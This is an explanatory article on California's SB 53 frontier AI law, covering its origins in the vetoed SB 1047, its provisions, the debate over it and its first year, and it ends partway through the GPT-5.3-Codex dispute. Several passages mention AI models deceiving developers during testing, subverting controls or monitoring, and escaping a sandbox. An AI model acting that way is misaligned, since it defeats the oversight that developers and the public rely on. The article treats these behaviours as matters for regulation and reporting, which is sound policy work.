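# California's SB 53: first step in AI safety law or weakened compromise

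## What SB 53 requires and how it followed the vetoed SB 1047

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish an account of how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report dangers and provides for planning a public computing cluster. It does not set a safety standard that models must meet or give any official the power to stop a release.

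Exactly a year before that signature, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener. The two bills share much of their wording, and SB 53 is easiest to understand by looking at what its drafters left out.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed in late August, would mainly have applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

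Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 has no comparable ban.

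SB 1047 would also have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer to publish a redacted copy of the findings. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds as the technology changed.

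The attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. The maximum for a repeat violation was 30 percent.

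Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, staunchly resisted SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected that small companies can also build risky models, so regulation should be based on the model rather than the size of its developer. They recalled this objection a year later in a letter that appears in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the later bill. The organizations that sponsored SB 1047 thought delay was dangerous. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

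In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who thought the state had no role in regulating risks to national security. But he objected to the bill's method of singling out models by their cost and scale, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, applying the same strict rules to a large model performing basic functions as to one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted any framework to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

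The first two objections are hard to reconcile with the bill Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, its coverage depends no more on the setting in which a model operates, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. Judged by the veto message, its scope is no better than SB 1047's and arguably worse. The two bills differ in the kind of duty they impose. SB 53 does more to meet the demand for evidence, since it is largely a scheme for producing it.

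### From the working group to the signed law

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In January 2025, while the group was still working, Wiener introduced SB 53, a smaller bill that came to cover whistleblowers and the computing cluster. The Senate passed an early version 37-0.

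The group published its final report in June 2025, under the motto "trust but verify". The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), also titled *SB 53*, quoted it at length. The group argued that developers know most about their own models, and that the tobacco industry had shown what happens when companies keep their research on risk to themselves. So it recommended public disclosure of risks and safeguards, a system for reporting harmful events, and wider protection for whistleblowers. It did not think disclosure was enough, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of so new a technology. It called third-party assessment "essential" because it would be independent of the companies and draw on far more people. The group was also wary of simple thresholds. It saw training computation as a first filter at most, and it advised against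 generic tests of company size because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models.

Wiener rewrote his bill around these recommendations on 8 July and announced the amendments the next day. The new text required large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents to the attorney general, but it left the amount of the penalties blank and did not require audits. The Assembly committee added audits a week later, with Wiener's agreement. Its staff compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam. They also conceded that few qualified AI auditors existed, so the audits would start only in 2030. The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a scale of penalties up to $10 million, and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, though not that they be able to do so.

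Amendments on 5 September removed much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its September analysis and attributed them to opponents' concerns. The audit requirement was dropped, the revenue threshold rose to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, which caused a separate dispute. Developers would give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, instead of publishing the assessments. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology would instead advise the Legislature on it. Incident reports would go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. In this form the bill passed the Senate 29-8 and the Assembly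 45-7.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown ability | Mandatory before training starts | Developer discloses whether it has it | No provision |
| Incident reporting | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the attorney general within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | To Cal OES within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
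| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general may seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or imminent danger, 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10,000 to $1 million by gravity; $10 million for repeats of the gravest kind | $1 million per violation |

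The final text of SB 53 includes most of the disclosure the working group recommended but little of the outside checking. It also relies on the kind of company-size test the group had advised against.

### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nearly all the demanding duties fall on large frontier developers.

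Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute uses the term for a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. And the model must have done one of these things:

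- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The July text counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. Under the signed text, a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervises it, so a criminal who directs an AI system step by step through an attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside that part of the definition, however great the damage. The law also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share value.

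### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it approaches ten matters. Four concern risk assessment: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards applied when a model crosses them, the review of those safeguards before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of third parties to check the results. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Finally, it must describe the use of national and international standards, the rules for updating the framework, and the internal governance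 meant to ensure that the company follows it.

The Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, though not consistently. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company not to comply with its own framework. But the company chooses the content and can weaken a commitment by amending the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also has some reason to keep its commitments vague, because vague commitments are hard to break. SB 1047 would have required protocols objective enough for a third party to check. The July version of SB 53 called for "specific detail" and would have had auditors report any passage too unclear to test, but the signed law has neither provision.

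The other public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to list only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. The system cards that companies already issue with new models can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and information related to cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

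SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally. Instead, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the state. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act and only officials who need the information may see them, so the public learns least about these internal models, which may be the most advanced.

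The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith does not violate the law.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

All frontier developers, large or not, have to report critical safety incidents. There are four kinds:

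- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

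Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. The July text made any theft of a model's weights reportable, but the final law requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. If a system escaped control and did $100 million of damage without hurting anyone, the incident would not count under the loss-of-control category, and the damage would fall short of the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Incidents in 2026 soon tested these limits.

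A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES does not have to review them. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow instead.

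The public will see information about incidents only in aggregate, if at all. Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology has until the same date to make its first recommendations on whether to change the definitions of covered models and developers.

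SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish their disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

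An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for their risks is not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of SB 53, but it helps less when a danger involves no legal violation. The working group had pointed out this gap, since a company can take a serious risk, even against its own policy, without doing anything illegal.

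Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. They apply if a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. For a large frontier developer with the minimum qualifying revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under that section for failing to do so.

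SB 53 overrides rules that cities and counties adopted in 2025 or later on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. It does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### CalCompute

CalCompute, the least contested part of SB 53, came from SB 1047 almost unchanged. It would be a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, that gives researchers and others without a large company's budget access to the computing power that AI work needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that universities would normally study whether a new technology is safe, but they cannot afford to work at the scale of the large developers.

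The law sets up a consortium to design the cluster, not to build it. Its 14 unpaid members come from universities, labor organizations, public interest groups and the technical community. Their report is due by 1 January 2027 and must cover costs, funding, governance and who may use the machines. The consortium dissolves after submitting the report. The section of the law that creates the consortium takes effect only once the Legislature appropriates funds for it.

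In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for CalCompute, was still seeking an appropriation and collecting nominations for a consortium that had no members. It is unclear whether the state has since found the money, and with less than a month to the deadline in early December, CalCompute is at best still being planned. For comparison, the coalition's overview of similar projects puts New York's Empire AI, a university consortium, at $400 million. Some California colleges have stopped waiting for shared facilities. Echelman (2026), in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, found them installing their own hardware and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while the University of California and the community colleges discussed doing more of the same.

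## Three views of the law: a sound first step, a weakened compromise, a mistake

CalCompute drew little argument, but the duties SB 53 puts on developers are disputed. People have mostly taken one of three positions: that the duties are a sound first step, that they are what is left of a better bill, or that California should not have imposed them at all. The first two positions overlap. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", a remark quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. The paper begins by calling the law a good first step, then describes its gaps at length.

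### A sound first step

The case for starting with disclosure rests on how little lawmakers know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets a legislature act in the meantime by getting information from the companies, which have most of it, without tying the state to a safety technique that may soon be out of date. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already called SB 53 a blueprint for this kind of evidence-gathering. The argument also answers the objection that the evidence is too thin to justify regulation, since a lack of evidence is a reason to require disclosure.

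Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, said the law would help provide all the evidence that informed policy needs, according to *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. That seems too hopeful, because the companies choose the tests and write the summaries, and what they report about internal models is confidential. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a broadly favorable commentary, leaves open whether the public reports will gradually become boilerplate.

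Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach also empowers government bodies to verify what companies tell them. Verification is weak in the law as signed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that Cal OES receives the incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs to get better at evaluating models, and it calls SB 53 "a critical first step". The report is well informed but not disinterested. Its co-author Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose approach it defends and has since joined Anthropic, and another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

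Supporters rely partly on public disclosure in place of official verification. Wiener's office contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a regulator. California's documents contain less detail, but anyone can read them. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security program at UC Berkeley, expected this public information to help reveal signs of threats in time.

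Supporters also argue that the law lets the state enforce the promises companies publish. Anthropic (2025) made this case when it endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks and test results, but that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back to compete. If disclosure is compulsory, no company gains an advantage by dropping it. This is a good argument for a legal duty even if the duty only copies current practice, because voluntary practice is most likely to fail when competition is fiercest. But the law can remove that advantage only among the companies it covers. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one large frontier developer from public information, OpenAI.

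Anthropic preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but it warned that SB 53's computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments of 5 September had just moved the bill in the opposite direction on both of these points. Anthropic did not include third-party audits among the improvements it wanted.

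The last argument for the law is that it was enacted. SB 1047 passed both houses with its audits and shutdown rules intact, but none of them took effect. Wiener presented SB 53 to the Assembly committee as a "light touch" bill, and parts of the industry that had fought SB 1047 accepted it. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a Meta spokesperson calls the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said California had shown it could lead on safety without stifling progress. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, whose affiliate Economic Security California Action also co-sponsored it, said in an Economic Security Project press release that the state could now hold AI developers accountable to the public.

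A weak law does more than a vetoed one, but that does not show every concession was necessary. In September the Legislature dropped audits that would not have started until 2030, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill that kept them.

### A weakened compromise

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected first that companies set their own standard. The law would let a developer write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. Nor would the law require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it found in a model already on the market. However, if the company's framework promises safeguards in that situation, failing to apply them would break the law.

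The group's second objection was that nobody systematically checks whether companies comply. The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or his own suspicions to learn of a violation, so he may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Newsom has since signed a separate bill that creates a framework for independent safety assessments, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but SB 53 still doesn't require an audit.

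SB 53 also gives officials no new authority to intervene if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted federal experts to have that authority, and wanted an agency to be able to set minimum standards and update the rules. The group worried less about a state law becoming outdated, because California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when members agree. That explains how the group could welcome SB 53 as a state law and oppose it as a national one.

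By comparison, New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the bill, so it showed only what a legislature would accept in 2025.

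Critics also complained that most incidents become reportable only once someone has been hurt. Wiener's office pointed to an exception for deceptive behavior by a model and called that requirement a world first. Its example was a model that gives deceptive answers during routine testing about how well its controls against bioweapons work. The developer would have to report the deception if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. This is better than waiting for casualties, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk rose enough.

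Despite these complaints, the advocates of stricter rules did not try to kill the bill. Its registered supporters included the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organized an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only business and technology-industry groups as opponents, but it warned that some groups might not have had time to reconsider their positions because the last amendments were less than a week old. Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which had supported early drafts, were later unhappy with the final text, mainly because of its section on whistleblowers.

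### The whistleblower amendments

Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 than they would under a law with audits, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has broken its own framework. The working group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Jason Winshell reported for the San Francisco Public Press in December 2025 that early drafts of the bill covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in early September limited the new protection to "covered employees", whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

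Dropping whistleblower protection for contractors is the most serious of these changes. AI companies often hire outsiders to evaluate their models and attack them to find weaknesses, and this is the kind of work that might reveal a danger. California's general whistleblower law does not cover contractors either. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. However, few people would want to risk their career on the chance that a court would agree.

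It is also unclear which employees the whistleblower section protects, and a court may have to decide. On a broad reading, it could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, because its definition of a critical safety incident is wider than the one for company reports and includes a theft of model weights that causes only a loss of property. On a narrow reading, it might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk.

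Some criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections went too far. A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before it has caused any harm, because the Legislature used the list of critical safety incidents to define who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Winshell's comparison of whistleblower laws nevertheless describes SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, likewise objected that employees should not have to wait for a death or injury before they can report a concern. Nor does an employee have to prove how much damage a danger would do, which Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said would take "a crystal ball." Reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists is enough, and the Institute for Law & AI considers that standard favorable to whistleblowers.

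Rosenberg's complaint is stronger when applied to the threshold itself. A danger that might kill 49 people does not qualify as a catastrophic risk unless it also threatens more than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger of significant harm to a single person. California's definition also excludes hundreds of deaths if they come from separate incidents. Luskin objected to the exemption for lawful federal activity, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were also lawful. An employee with a reasonable worry has to estimate the scale of an event that may have no precedent, and may decide to say nothing.

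In the bill's defense, Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Winshell that protecting too many people would lead more of them to abuse the protection, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. That concern explains the compromise better than it justifies it, because a statute can protect disclosures to the attorney general without protecting disclosures to the press, as SB 53 does.

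SB 53 gives every employee more to report. The state's general whistleblower law covers violations of the act, so staff outside the safety team can now report that a large developer has misled the public about its framework, departed from it or concealed a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the section's major success. How much it helps depends on the framework, however, because staff have fewer violations to report if the company promises less in it.

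Wiener also said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect warnings about practices that might be legal. Winshell found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads had done this for years, and had covered contractors too. Luskin preferred a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current and former employees and contractors and set no threshold of deaths or damage.

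It is still uncertain who asked for the September changes. Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the public relations and economic downsides of broad protection. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. His spokesman acknowledged discussions with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, but neither shows who proposed the new definition.

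Business groups thought even the narrowed section went too far. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, argued in *More on SB 53* (2025) that it could become a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation, obtain a court order on a low standard of proof and keep the job during the company's appeal. He also expected plaintiffs' lawyers to search the quarterly summaries of internal complaints that directors must receive. The risk of blocked layoffs looks smaller under the statute, because the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and the company may still dismiss someone for unrelated conduct. California's general law already offers similar court orders to any employee who reports a legal violation.

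### A mistake

Those who thought SB 53 was a mistake often said that a state was the wrong regulator. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, did not name SB 53 but proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that conflicting rules would help Chinese competitors, and that states lacked the sensitive information and national security expertise for serious testing. He warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which builders often blame for delays. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) said that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer.

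The point about testing is sound but hardly applies to SB 53, which does not ask the state to test models. The law already addresses duplication in incident reporting by letting Cal OES accept an equally strict federal rule. OpenAI's proposal was much looser, because a signature alone would have counted as compliance. A year later, after hacking incidents involving its own models, the company was asking California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

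Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047, though they are sometimes cited as opponents of SB 53. In 2024, they and six other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom about SB 1047, calling the dangers behind the bill "hypothetical". Neither regretted this when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked in 2026. Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level and called for an institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding results.

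Many supporters of SB 53 also wanted federal rules. Anthropic said so in its endorsement, but added that advances in AI would not wait for consensus in Washington. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, said the law filled a gap that the federal government had left. This seems right, because a state has reason to defer to a better regulator only if that regulator is about to act, and Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

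Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, raised more practical objections in their letter to the Assembly committee. They feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the confidential summaries from Cal OES. They considered a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also said a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. The security concern is reasonable, since the summaries could describe weaknesses in unreleased models. The other objections are weaker, because $1 million is the maximum fine and the amount depends on severity, and because developers may amend a report as they learn more.

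The trade groups and Chilson also feared that a developer would be responsible for changes other people made to its model. The law requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, which most naturally means a version the developer itself releases. As Chilson suggested, one more sentence in the statute would have settled this.

SB 53 exempts smaller firms from its heaviest duties, which weakens another common objection to regulation, that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones cannot. Chilson conceded that the exemption might prevent the law from protecting incumbents, but he called it illogical because a powerful model is no safer when a small company trains it. He also noted that roughly 9,100 American companies have sales above $500 million, so a bank or retailer of that size would face the full set of duties if it trained its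 own frontier model. He expected most such firms to license a model instead. Lehane wanted California to spare small developers, while the trade groups complained that it had.

Chilson's deeper objection was that the risks are small and the law would do little to reduce them, so its costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. Anyone who agrees that the risks are small should reject SB 53, and probably any stronger law too. Americans for Responsible Innovation held a view close to his on how little the law would do, but wanted to add duties rather than remove them.

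The largest companies were less openly hostile than in 2024. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz are not among the committee's registered opponents. The San Francisco Public Press, citing *Rolling Stone*, wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had still worked to weaken the bill.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on whether disclosure without outside checks changes what companies do, or at least what the state knows. The supporters' case relies on at least one of these changes. Companies might test more carefully because they have to publish the results, or officials might learn of a danger they would otherwise have missed. If developers mostly publish what they would have published anyway, and serious events fall outside the reporting rules, then the critics who wanted audits were right that the law needed them, and Chilson was right that the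 paperwork achieves little.

The other open question is whether a modest law makes a stronger one more likely. Anthropic expected lawmakers to build on SB 53, and the Carnegie report's case for evidence depends on someone later acting on it. But other legislatures can also copy a weak law, or a governor can point to it as a reason to say the problem has been dealt with. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the act. Rosenberg said SB 53 was "nowhere near good enough" if it turned out to be the only AI safety law California ever signed.

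## Did the disclosure rules work in their first year?

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the state has not yet released any figures on it. The first summary of the confidential incident reports is not due until January 2027. For now, outsiders have to judge the law by what companies have published and by two disputed cases, both involving OpenAI.

### What companies published

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published new or expanded safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. SB 53 does not require numerical thresholds or audits. It is hard to say how much the law contributed to the new documents, because the major developers were already publishing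 frameworks and European rules also pushed them to do so.

The content did not always get stronger. The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026).

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework written to satisfy SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, considers the compliance framework much less substantial than the voluntary policy. In the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February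 2026, Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's central promise, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 would probably have allowed this even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, because the law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification.

Gallagher also describes a dispute with Google over an update to a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, released on 12 February. The update scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this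 new model from the start. If so, Google should have published a transparency report a week earlier, but this is unconfirmed.

No public study seems to have graded the frameworks against each of the ten matters SB 53 lists. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) came closest, by testing whether readers can follow the changes companies make. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of published frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. Companies gave an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these changes, a reader of the account could not have learned which commitment had changed and in what direction. For 30 percent, the account did not mention even the general kind of commitment involved. For instance, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its risk thresholds while announcing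 that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The companies' accounts left out 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

SB 53's requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks made no visible difference. Companies failed to identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction, and the sample includes companies that SB 53 may not cover, such as South Korea's Naver. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the classification, and no second person classified the changes independently. Still, the result is consistent with the statute, which requires a company to explain why it changed its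 framework but not to list what it changed. Anthropic's compliance framework does include a list of changes, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the list against them.

Zhu found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made 44 material changes to its framework between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of them. This may have breached SB 53, which requires a published justification for material modifications. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and whether it did depends partly on whether the company meets the law's revenue test.

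### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had violated SB 53 came in the law's second month. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as its first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its framework.

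The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks of each capability level, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI will apply. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. Misalignment here means that a model deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column describes how a model might get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

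The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The text supports the Midas Project's reading, because a phrase that explains a risk does not obviously limit the safeguard listed beside it. OpenAI's reading has some basis, though, since the safeguard is meant to address that risk. The wording had also raised some doubt before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. But OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release,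 as SB 53 allows. It instead announced its interpretation only in the document that accompanied the model.

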